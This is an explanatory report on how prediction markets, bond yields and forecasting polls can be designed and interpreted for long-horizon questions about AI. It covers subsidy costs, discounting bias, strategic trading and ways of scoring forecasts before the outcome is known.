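The first trader earns an expected $368 of the $693 by correcting the price from 50% to 10%, so the sponsor spends more than half the budget on information that every informed person already had. An average of $325 remains for the next five years, and much of that may also be wasted. If nobody learns anything until the official announcement, whoever trades fastest after it collects all the remaining money for news the sponsor would have heard anyway.

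*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that sponsors minimise their expected cost by opening the market at their own best estimate. If the sponsor opens at 10%, it avoids paying traders $368 for information it already has, and its expected cost is at most $325. However, it needs a larger reserve because it can lose up to $2,303 if the question resolves YES, compared with $105 if it resolves NO.

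The remaining money still rewards large surprises much more than small ones. Someone who finds evidence that raises the probability from 10% to 30% earns an expected $154, about 73 times as much as someone whose evidence raises it from 10% to 12%. Yet a five-year forecast may depend on many small revisions, each of which takes work.

One remedy is to start with a small *b* and raise it every year without changing the price. Adding $200 to *b* while the price is 10% increases the sponsor's expected cost by at most $65 and the worst-case loss by $461. The sponsor would then have new money to offer in 2029 or 2030, no matter how much early traders had earned.

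Other proposals adjust liquidity automatically. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) describes a market that becomes more liquid as people trade more. The design rules out riskless profits, but the paper leaves open whether the sponsor's loss stays bounded and whether traders still have reason to be honest. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier designs on the grounds that their liquidity can only grow. Its design blends several versions of the automated trader and changes their weights as trading proceeds, while keeping the sponsor's loss bounded. In simulations, liquidity rose during sustained trading and fell as the automated trader's exposure increased. Both approaches respond to trading activity, so neither helps much with a question that attracts almost no trades in its first three years.

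A schedule fixed in advance avoids that problem. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, treat the subsidy as money that flows to informed traders whenever news makes the quoted price out of date. They show how to vary liquidity so that expected losses follow a chosen path, such as a fifth of the budget each year. They assume that the sponsor knows the resolution date and how fast information will arrive, and that prices move without jumps. The running example has a fixed resolution date, but nobody knows when the important news will come, and a single announcement could move the price by 30 points.

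### Constant-product makers

Some platforms use a constant-product maker, and Manifold adopted a variant when it dropped the dynamic pool. Constant-product makers belong to a family of automated traders common in decentralised finance, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the LMSR as that family's conceptual ancestor. Suppose the sponsor deposits $1,000, which creates a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO contracts. Each trade must keep the number of YES contracts in the pool multiplied by the number of NO contracts at 1,000,000. The price of YES is the NO contracts' share of all contracts in the pool.

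A trader who wants to move the price to 10% pays in $2,000, which adds 2,000 YES and 2,000 NO contracts. They then take out 2,667 NO contracts, leaving 3,000 YES and 333 NO. If they believe the probability is 10%, they expect to gain $400. The sponsor can lose at most the $1,000 deposit, so the first correction uses 40% of the maximum loss, compared with 53% under the LMSR, and leaves more for later traders.

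Moallemi and colleagues find that a constant-product market maker loses the same fraction of its value at any price if evidence moves the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in steps of constant size. Its cost is therefore easier to predict than the LMSR's, but the maker still spends money correcting a badly chosen opening price.

### Dates, conditions and combinations

An LMSR can cover a whole range of dates at once, whereas a yes/no question about 2031 doesn't show whether 2028 is more likely than 2030. The sponsor could offer 61 outcomes, one for each month from January 2027 to December 2031 and one for "later or never". If all started at the same price, the sponsor's maximum loss with *b* = $1,000 would be 1,000 × ln 61, or $4,111. Traders could buy any interval, such as the whole of 2029, and the prices would form a probability distribution over dates. The prices would also be consistent,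 so "by the end of 2029" could never cost more than "by the end of 2030", as it can with separate contracts.

Carnegie Mellon University ran a market of this kind on the opening date of a new computer science building, with 365 possible days, according to Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*. Their designs handle far finer divisions by arranging the intervals in a tree, so that doubling the number of intervals adds only about one step to each calculation. One design runs separate markets for coarse and fine intervals, each with its own *b*, and removes inconsistencies between them. For an AI question, the sponsor could spend most of the money on getting the year right and a little on the month.

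The LMSR also allows conditional bets. Suppose the market gives a new AI licensing law a 40% chance of passing, and a serious AI accident a 10% chance if the law passes. A trader who thinks the accident risk under the law is only 5% can bet on that without betting on whether the law passes. They buy contracts that pay if the law passes and no accident happens, and sell contracts that pay if the law passes and an accident happens. With *b* = $1,000, they gain $54 if the law passes without an accident and lose $693 if it passes and an accident follows. If the law fails, they neither gain nor lose.

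This bet leaves the law's own probability at 40%. Hanson proves that only the logarithmic rule has this property when there are three or more outcomes. People can therefore bet on what they understand without changing estimates they know nothing about. But the incentive is small because the law will probably fail. The trader's expected gain is only $6.68 on a bet that could lose almost $700.

Hanson suggests using conditional prices to guide decisions, by comparing the forecasts under different choices. But if legislators pass a licensing law only when AI already looks dangerous, the forecast accident risk will be higher with the law than without it, even if the law makes accidents less likely. Hanson also assumes that people can later verify the outcomes with little controversy, which would be difficult for a loosely defined "serious accident".

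Combining questions into one market does not increase the total subsidy. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so the sponsor's maximum loss is 1,000 × ln 1,024, or $6,931, exactly ten times the maximum loss on one question. A sponsor could combine questions about a treaty, a chip shortage and several capability thresholds, and let traders bet on any connection between them. The difficulty is finding enough people who know about those connections.

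Computation also limits how many questions a market can combine. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 combinations, and a computer can update that many prices instantly, so a sponsor with ten carefully chosen AI questions need not worry about this limit. Fifty questions, however, have about a million billion combinations. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) proves that exact LMSR pricing is #P-hard for several simple kinds of bet, including bets on which horse will finish in which position. This means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logical puzzle, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that. Approximations exist for some cases, and research on special cases continues. For example, *Low-Crossing Spanning Paths via Quasi-Uniform Sampling and their Applications* (2026) discusses bets on which candidates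 will finish at the top of a field.

### When traders wait or bluff

People who can trade more than once under a market scoring rule may do better by waiting, or by bluffing, which means pushing the price the wrong way and profiting when others follow. Whether either strategy is profitable depends on how the traders' information is related. Chen, Reeves and colleagues examined one case in 2007, Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami examined another in 2008, and *Gaming Prediction Markets* combines their results.

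In the 2007 case, traders have separate evidence about the same hidden fact. Suppose an existing AI system is equally likely to meet or miss a threshold, and two laboratories have each run a private test that is right 80% of the time. With *b* = $1,000 and an opening price of 50%, the laboratory that trades first expects to earn $193. The second expects $126, because its result partly repeats what the price already shows. Each laboratory therefore wants to trade first. Chen and colleagues prove that when the tests' errors are independent in this way, immediate honest trading is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing strategy alone.

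Dimitrov and Sami studied traders who each know about a different, independent cause of the outcome. Suppose a system will meet the threshold only if a new chip and a new training method both work, and each has an even chance. One trader knows whether the chip works, and another knows whether the method does. The price opens at 25%. If both trade honestly, the first expects to earn $216 and the second $347, because the second can combine both pieces of information, so each would now prefer to wait.

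Bluffing can pay even more. A trader who knows that the chip has failed could spend $405 to raise the price to 50%, as if it had worked. If the other trader knows that the method works and believes the bluff, they might push the price to 99%. The bluffer can then buy NO and earn about $4,600. A wary trader would move the price less, but would also respond less to honest trades. Dimitrov and Sami found that honest trading is generally not an equilibrium when the pieces of information are independent, and that no equilibrium guarantees full disclosure after a finite number of trades.

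Questions about AI progress probably involve both kinds of information. Several people may have tested the same model, while others know separately about chips, data or a company's plans. Chen and colleagues propose discouraging delay by shrinking the gains and losses from later rounds of trading. They prove that, for two traders with independent information, the price then approaches the fully informed probability exponentially. Over five years, however, the discount also reduces the payment for news that nobody could have known at the start.

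Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, reached a more general result without relying on discounts or on either kind of independence. He calls a contract separable if, roughly, whenever its value is still uncertain, at least one trader may have information that would change the estimate. In every equilibrium, as trading nears its end, the price of such a contract approaches the probability that traders would reach by pooling everything they know. The chip-and-method contract is separable, so bluffing could delay this convergence but not prevent it.

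Some contracts are not separable. Suppose a contract pays $1 if exactly one of two companies has met a threshold, and each company has an independent 50% chance of having met it. An insider at each company knows only their own company's result, so each still puts the probability of a payout at 50%. If the price opens at $0.50, neither insider trades, even though together they know the answer. A sponsor could avoid this by asking about each company separately.

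Ostrovsky's theorem applies to information that traders already have when the market opens, and it describes the price only as trading approaches its end. In a market that closes in 2031, strategic traders could therefore keep the price wrong for years without contradicting the theorem.

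## Theory: discounting and the value of a distant payout

Strategic traders can keep a price wrong for years, and so can honest traders who would rather keep their money in the bank. In the running example, a dollar due at the end of 2031 is worth 82.2 cents at the end of 2026. A trader who thinks YES has a 10% chance and cares only about expected profit will then pay at most 8.2 cents for YES and 74.0 cents for NO. The NO limit corresponds to a YES price of 26.0 cents, so at any YES price between 8.2 and 26.0 cents this trader buys neither.

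In general, if *d* is today's value of a dollar due at resolution and *p* is the trader's probability, nobody who believes *p* will trade at a YES price between *pd* and 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*. At 4% interest and a 10% belief, the limits are these:

| Time to resolution | Value today of $1 | Most a buyer pays for YES | Most a buyer pays for NO | YES prices that attract neither side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
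| 2 years | 92.5¢ | 9.2¢ | 83.2¢ | 9.2¢ to 16.8¢ |
| 5 years | 82.2¢ | 8.2¢ | 74.0¢ | 8.2¢ to 26.0¢ |
| 20 years | 45.6¢ | 4.6¢ | 41.1¢ | 4.6¢ to 58.9¢ |

The band is 1 − *d* wide whatever people believe, but for unlikely events most of it lies above the believed probability. For a 50% belief, the five-year band runs from 41.1 to 58.9 cents, with the belief in the middle. For a 10% belief, nearly all of the band lies above 10 cents.

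### The effect on each mechanism

An exchange with an order book must collect a full dollar to create one YES and one NO contract. If everyone believes the probability is 10%, the question resolves in five years and the interest rate is 4%, the two buyers will pay at most 82.2 cents between them, so no contracts are created. Over those five years, two people who plan to hold until resolution will trade only if their probabilities differ by at least 21.7 percentage points. Over twenty years, even a person certain of YES and a person certain of NO would not trade, because each would pay at most 45.6 cents. At 4%, trade between such people becomes impossible after a little under 18 years. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives a yield of 5.07% on ten-year US government bonds in early December, which would lower the limit to about 14 years.

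Traders can shorten their own wait by selling early. Someone who expects news next month can buy today, sell after the news, and lose almost no interest. But each pair of contracts ties up a dollar until resolution, so its holders together forgo about four cents of interest a year, no matter how often the contracts are resold.

An LMSR doesn't need two willing buyers, but the band still limits it. If the price opens at 50%, a trader who believes 10% buys NO until it costs 74.0 cents, which puts YES at 26%. With *b* at $1,000, they buy about 1,045 contracts for $653. With *b* at $10,000, they buy ten times as many for ten times the money and stop at the same price. A larger subsidy means it takes more contracts to move the price, but the trader still buys only while the next contract costs less than its discounted payout.

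The final price therefore depends on the sponsor's opening price. An LMSR that opened at 5% would rise to 8.2%, and one that opened at 15% would stay there. On a twenty-year question, an opening price of 50% would attract no trades, even if everyone believed the probability was 10%.

People who bet on the first day of a five-year parimutuel pool lose as much in interest as they would to a fee of 17.8% of the pot, which is close to the 20% that American racetracks keep.

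### Why prices drift towards 50%

At a YES price of 10 cents, a trader who thinks the probability is 12% expects to gain two cents on a ten-cent outlay, a 20% return. A trader who thinks it is 8% can buy NO and also expect to gain two cents, but on a 90-cent outlay, a 2.2% return. Antweiler built a model on this difference in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*. Traders take part only if they expect to beat their other investments, and at low prices YES buyers meet that condition far more easily than NO buyers. As Maresca explains the model, the price must then rise above the average belief until equal shares of traders want each side. At high prices, NO buyers have the advantage, which pushes the price down.

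A simple crowd shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 60%, so the average is 30%, and each person either buys one contract or stays out. With savings at 4%, the price that balances the two sides is:

| Time to resolution | YES price | Share of the crowd that trades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0¢ | 100% |
| 2 years | 31.5¢ | 86% |
| 5 years | 33.6¢ | 64% |
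| 10 years | 36.5¢ | 20% |
| 20 years | No trade | 0% |

In this crowd, discounting multiplies the distance between the price and 50 cents by *d*, so the five-year price is 20 × 0.822 = 16.4 cents below 50. People with moderate views drop out, so the longer the wait, the more the price depends on people with extreme views.

Discounting distorts low probabilities most. When YES costs less than 17.8 cents, NO costs more than 82.2 cents, which would grow to more than a dollar in savings over five years. Even someone certain that the answer is NO should then refuse to hold it for that long. In the running example, where everyone believes the probability is 10%, an order book could therefore show 10% only if NO buyers expected to resell, ignored their other investment options or received interest.

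Page and Clemen (2013) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that traders could invest elsewhere. Their traders prefer money now to money later, so people whose beliefs are near the price stay out. More of them stay out on the side with the more expensive contract, which again biases the price towards 50%. Page and Clemen also looked for the bias in exchange records, where it is harder to separate from the effects of having little information about distant events.

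### Remedies and the costs they remove

The most direct remedy is to pay interest on collateral. If the exchange invests each dollar at 4% and pays the winner the resulting $1.22 after five years, the band disappears for someone whose alternative is a savings account, and the fair price is 10 cents again. The band remains for traders who expect higher returns elsewhere. Maresca notes that a diversified portfolio might earn 50% or more over five years. A trader who expects 50% would not trade at YES prices between 6.7 and 40.0 cents without interest, or between 8.1 and 27.0 cents with it. Interest at the savings rate leaves this trader about as reluctant to trade as a saver who receives no interest.

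Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest on a position's current market value, so a trader who spends $500 on contracts that then halve in price earns interest on only $250.

Antweiler proposes that the operator invest the market's cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that suit traders' different attitudes to risk. In a simple version, traders would pay for contracts in units of an index fund, and each winning contract would pay one unit. This removes the opportunity cost for people who would have held the fund anyway. Warren Buffett and the asset manager Protégé Partners similarly invested the stakes of their ten-year bet, which began in 2008, first in bonds and later in shares.

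However, the fund's value may depend on the answer. If a unit of the fund would be worth twice as much in 2031 with a YES as with a NO, a YES contract pays out when units are more valuable. Someone who gives YES a 10% chance and cares only about expected dollar value would then pay 18% of a unit for the contract.

The organiser of a parimutuel pool holds all the stakes and can invest them, which removes the loss for people who bet on the first day. But if everyone shares the proceeds equally, a dollar staked in December 2031 earns the same as one staked in 2026, and people have even more reason to wait. The organiser could correct this by crediting early stakes with their growth, so that a dollar from 2026 counts as $1.22 by the end.

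Loans let traders withdraw cash while keeping their positions. A loan at 4% doesn't remove the cost of tying up money, because a saver who borrows at 4% and earns 4% gains nothing. An interest-free loan removes that cost for the trader, but the lender forgoes the interest and may never be repaid if the position becomes worthless. Futures exchanges reduce the collateral by letting traders deposit only part of their possible loss and top it up as prices move. This is riskier for AI questions because one announcement could wipe out a deposit overnight.

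Play money has no use outside the site, so players give up no bank interest or stock market returns, but they do give up the chance to bet it on other questions. A skilled player might double it several times on questions that resolve within weeks. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, an essay by a developer at the play-money site PlayMoney, gives the example of a contract at 2%, on which NO buyers need about 50 times as much capital as YES buyers. It suggests rewarding long-term forecasts with reputation points that nobody has to stake, which also leaves players' money free for other bets.

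### When the answer changes what money is worth

Only one of these remedies, the index fund, addresses a second distortion. A trader cares about what the payout can buy and how much they will need it, and transformative AI could change both. If AI made everyone much richer, an extra dollar would matter less. Under the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume, doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar.

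Let *w* be the value of a dollar if the answer is YES, relative to its value if the answer is NO. Once interest has removed the effect of waiting, the fair YES price is *pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*). For a trader who believes 10%, it varies as follows:

| Value of a dollar if YES, relative to NO | Fair YES price |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 18.2¢ |
| The same | 10.0¢ |
| Half as much | 5.3¢ |
| A tenth as much | 1.1¢ |
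| Nothing | 0¢ |

A price of 5 cents could therefore mean that traders think the event has a 5% chance, or that they think it has a 10% chance and that money would be worth half as much to them if it happened. More trading would not show which they believe. This problem could badly distort the price of a contract on whether AI will do most paid work by 2040, but it hardly affects one on next month's coding benchmark, because the result will leave most people's finances unchanged.

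Money could also become more valuable. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which automation moves income from workers to the owners of AI systems, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Someone who expects that would want a payout just before the transition and might pay more than 10 cents for YES.

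Hedgers push the price in either direction. A translator who would lose half their income if the threshold were met might reasonably pay up to 18 cents for YES as insurance. A shareholder in an AI company would already be rich in that case, so a payout on NO is more useful to them. If one group has much more money to hedge with than the other, the price moves towards the side that group is buying, and an outsider may mistake the hedging for a change in belief.

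Holding collateral in an index fund could offset part of this distortion. If the fund's value and the trader's income both double on a YES, each dollar is worth half as much to the trader but each unit of the fund is worth twice as many dollars, so the fair price is again 10% of a unit. The correction fails for the translator, whose income falls on a YES.

### Bets on catastrophe

Extinction is the extreme case, in which the payout on YES is worth nothing. If people survive a catastrophe but are left poorer, a dollar is worth more to them, so the price would overstate the probability. According to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a Manifold question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 once traded at 30%. The essay attributes the high price to locked-up capital, since players who thought 30% absurd had to tie up 70 units of play money for years to gain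 30.

People can still bet on extinction if the pessimist receives the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

Suppose a sceptic pays a pessimist $100 at the end of 2026, to be repaid with interest five years later if humanity survives. The sceptic wants at least $122, which is what the $100 would have grown to in savings. The pessimist, who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, sees a 90% chance of having to repay and so can promise up to $135. If they agree on $130, the terms imply an extinction risk of about 6.4%, which lies between the sceptic's zero and the pessimist's 10%.

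Such bets are hard to turn into a market. The pessimist benefits only by spending the $100 before extinction, so the sceptic can't ask for collateral and has to trust the pessimist to pay. A 6.4% chance that the pessimist defaults would justify the same $130, so an observer can't tell from the terms whether they reflect fear of extinction or doubts about the borrower. And a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no reason to accept the bet.

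### Interest rates as a signal

If a bet on extinction is a loan, expectations about AI should also affect ordinary loans. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, whether the technology goes well or badly. They define the good outcome as economic growth above 30% a year and the bad one as human extinction. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save. With less money available to borrow, borrowers must offer higher rates. The standard formula is roughly:

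real interest rate = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility γ equals 1, so an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by one point. An extra point of yearly extinction risk also raises it by one point.

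The bond market is attractive because it is enormous and nobody has to rule on whether AGI has arrived. But the signal is weak when probabilities are modest. If investors decide there is a 10% chance that money will be worthless within ten years, the price of a ten-year inflation-linked bond should fall by 10%, which raises its yield by only about one percentage point. Under logarithmic utility, a 10% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% after five years would add about 0.7 points to the yield.

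Chow and colleagues support the link to growth with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Many of those periods overlap, so there are fewer independent tests than data points. A separate analysis that estimates real rates using inflation forecasts from 89 countries gives similar results. Share prices are a poorer guide, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, while fear of extinction lowers the value of shares.

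*AGI and the EMH*, the blog post that became the paper, appeared in January 2023, when the real yield on ten-year US bonds was 1.6%. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in 2021. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. A trader who believed the second could bet against long-term bonds, but would profit only if other investors changed their minds while money still had value.

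By 2 December 2026 the real yield on ten-year US bonds had reached 2.91%, according to EconoTimes. If AI explained the entire rise since January 2023, the implied chance that money becomes worthless within a decade would have risen by about 12 percentage points. Few analysts would attribute the entire rise to AI. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and named inflation and government deficits as the main causes. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Borrowing to build data centres can push up rates even if lenders don't expect AI to be transformative.

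Two episodes in the autumn of 2026 point in different directions. Yardeni (2026) reports in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that yields fell on a day of worries about AI in October, despite unexpectedly high inflation figures. In November, AI shares fell sharply and long-term yields barely moved. Brooks (2026) takes this as evidence in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that deficits caused the rise. Single episodes can't settle the matter, because other news arrives at the same time.

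### Bond yields around AI releases

Event studies are meant to isolate AI's effect by averaging over many dates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. With random dates within each year, changes this large would occur about 4% of the time in windows of 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time in windows of 30.

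Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus' AGI question to sort the releases. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when the median date moved closer, and showed no significant change around the 13 when it moved further away. So the effect was strongest when forecasters thought AI was progressing faster, but Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest that yields should rise in those cases.

Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release either lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points respectively, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large. They also compared ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds that pay out on the same date. A change in the chance that money becomes worthless would affect both equally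 and leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio changed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Several other mechanisms could lower yields even when investors expect faster growth:

- AI may enrich shareholders while reducing the expected incomes of the people whose savings determine bond prices.
- Wealthy households save more of what they gain, so a boom in AI shares can increase the supply of savings.
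- Faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

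Growth may not affect interest rates as the simple formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new products that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, people may save more to afford them, and interest rates need not rise.

The choice of releases also affects the result. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models, including 23 open ones, whose weights anyone could download. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the average over all releases was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Investors may care about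 who profits from AI as well as how fast it advances, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

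## Polls, and ways to reward forecasts before the outcome is known

A prediction poll ties up no money and needs no counterparty, so it produces a forecast even for a distant question that interests only five people. But the organiser has to combine the answers by formula and find a way to reward people for working on them. Both tasks get harder as the horizon grows.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 7.3% and the median is 1%. Averaging the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and converting back to a probability gives 1.6%.

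Extreme forecasts affect the three methods differently. If the highest forecaster moves from 30% to 60%, the mean rises to 13.3%, the log-odds average rises only to 2.0%, and the median stays the same. If the lowest forecaster moves from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean barely changes, but the log-odds average falls to 0.4%. A single forecast of zero would make the log-odds average zero.

Some organisers then extremize the result, pushing it away from 50% with the formula *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. They do this because each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 20%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would estimate 5.9%, and extremizing the average with *a* = 2 gives the same figure. But if the two had read the same report, the right answer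 would still be 20%.

Extremizing can also move a forecast of a rare event in the wrong direction. Suppose the two people start at 10%, and separate evidence raises each person's forecast to 20%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would now say 36%, but the formula still gives 5.9%, because it treats 50% as the starting point.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the settings that the Good Judgment Project used in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. The project set *a* at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of "superforecasters", people who had finished a season in the top 2%. With these settings, the five forecasts of an AI catastrophe could produce any of the following figures:

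| Method | Not extremized | *a* = 1.32 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Mean of log-odds | 1.6% | 0.43% | 0.21% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The highest figure is more than 70 times the lowest, although the five people's opinions are the same throughout.

The project also gave more weight to people with good track records. In the superforecaster teams, the most accurate person had about 13 times the weight of the person with median accuracy. The mean would be 23% if the forecaster at 30% had 13 times everyone else's weight, and 2.2% if the forecaster at 0.1% did.

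Finally, a recency filter drops old forecasts that people haven't updated. The project kept roughly the newest 20% for ordinary teams and a larger share for superforecasters. A filter like this is essential on a question that stays open for decades, but it can leave very few forecasts. If the organiser keeps only the newest three of the five, the mean can range from 0.5%, when those are the three lowest, to 12%, when they are the three highest.

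The project could estimate good settings because it had 346 resolved questions from its first three seasons, and its typical question lasted 82 days. Nobody has hundreds of resolved 25-year questions about AI. Even with that data, the project's full formula was only slightly more accurate than a simple average. We therefore have little basis for extremizing a forecast of a distant AI risk, or for giving one person 13 times the usual weight.

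### Waiting for a score

A $100 prize due at the end of 2050 is worth about $39 at the end of 2026 if savings earn 4%. The incentive to be careful is much smaller. If an organiser pays $1,000 per Brier point, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% expects to gain 98 cents, discounted from 2050, by reporting 10% instead of 5%. The forecaster also has to trust that the organiser will still exist then.

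Delaying scores weakens the incentive for honesty, but it distorts that incentive only when the scoring date depends on the answer. For example, a question about whether something will happen by 2031 can resolve YES at any time but NO only at the end. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) prove in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that a proper scoring rule then stops being proper for anyone who values earlier rewards more.

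In the running example, suppose that if a system meets the threshold, it will do so in mid-2029, two and a half years before the deadline. A forecaster who discounts the future at 4% a year gives the YES score about 1.10 times the weight of the NO score. If they believe the probability of YES is 10%, their best report is 10.9%. At a discount rate of 20%, which a forecaster might apply if they doubt that the organiser will ever pay, the best report is 14.9%.

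The bias is larger for questions about dates. Hoga and Lehmann show that, under a common extension of the Brier score to whole distributions, the best report shifts probability towards earlier dates. For example, someone might think an AI milestone is equally likely to occur at any time in the next 20 years, so their median is ten years away. If they receive their score when it occurs, they should report a median of 8.1 years at a 4% discount rate, or 5.8 years at 10%.

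The bias reverses if a question can resolve early only as NO. On a question about whether an AI treaty will survive until 2035, forecasters have a reason to understate the chance of survival, because they would be scored sooner if the treaty collapsed.

Hoga and Lehmann report strong evidence of the predicted effect in Metaculus data, and conclude that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that they happen early. Other errors can outweigh this bias, as on the Millennium Prize question, where the median date was about nine years too late. Organisers could remove the bias by paying everyone at the deadline, even if the event happens sooner, but the rewards would then arrive even later.

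### Reciprocal scoring

An organiser who can't wait for the outcome can reward forecasters by comparing their answers with each other. The simplest version pays people when their answers match, but this discourages them from using what only they know. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph. They are more likely to be paid if they label it "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx", because few other people will know the species.

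In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with good forecasting records, splitting them into two groups, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The organiser can pay them as soon as the forecasts are in. This also helps with questions about human extinction, because forecasters who report a high risk can be paid before any extinction occurs.

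The argument for honesty is that skilled people expect other skilled people to look for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without communicating. But other answers can be Schelling points too. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone.

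If Anna always does the serious modelling, and the other two know that someone will, only the third outcome is stable. But this assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer, which is questionable for AI risk because well-informed people disagree enormously about it.

Another weakness is that forecasters have an incentive to ignore private information, such as a laboratory's unpublished test results, if the other group can't know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. This works for obscure public information but not for company secrets.

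In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants answered ten questions about conditions on 30 June, less than four weeks away, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- They promised one group $100 for each of the five best Brier scores.
- They promised another group $100 for each of the five forecasts closest to those of a superforecaster panel.
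- They gave the control group five $100 prizes by lottery.

The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better:

| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of full distributions | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
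| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Both kinds of scoring produced better forecasts than the control group's. They did not differ significantly on best estimates, but Brier scoring did somewhat better on full distributions. However, the experiment did not test two groups trying to predict each other. Lehmann points out that participants were predicting a panel of superforecasters, and may have treated it as a close substitute for the truth. The panel was also competing for prizes based on real outcomes, and nobody can award such prizes promptly for a question about 2050.

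### When both groups make the same mistake

A second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters to estimate American deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 possible policies. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

Both teams also forecast far too few deaths. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but the United States reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. A forecaster who had foreseen the true numbers would have earned less by reporting them, because the organiser paid for closeness to the other team. Both teams could also draw on the same published models and news, so their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy.

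Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven put the average difference at 15%.

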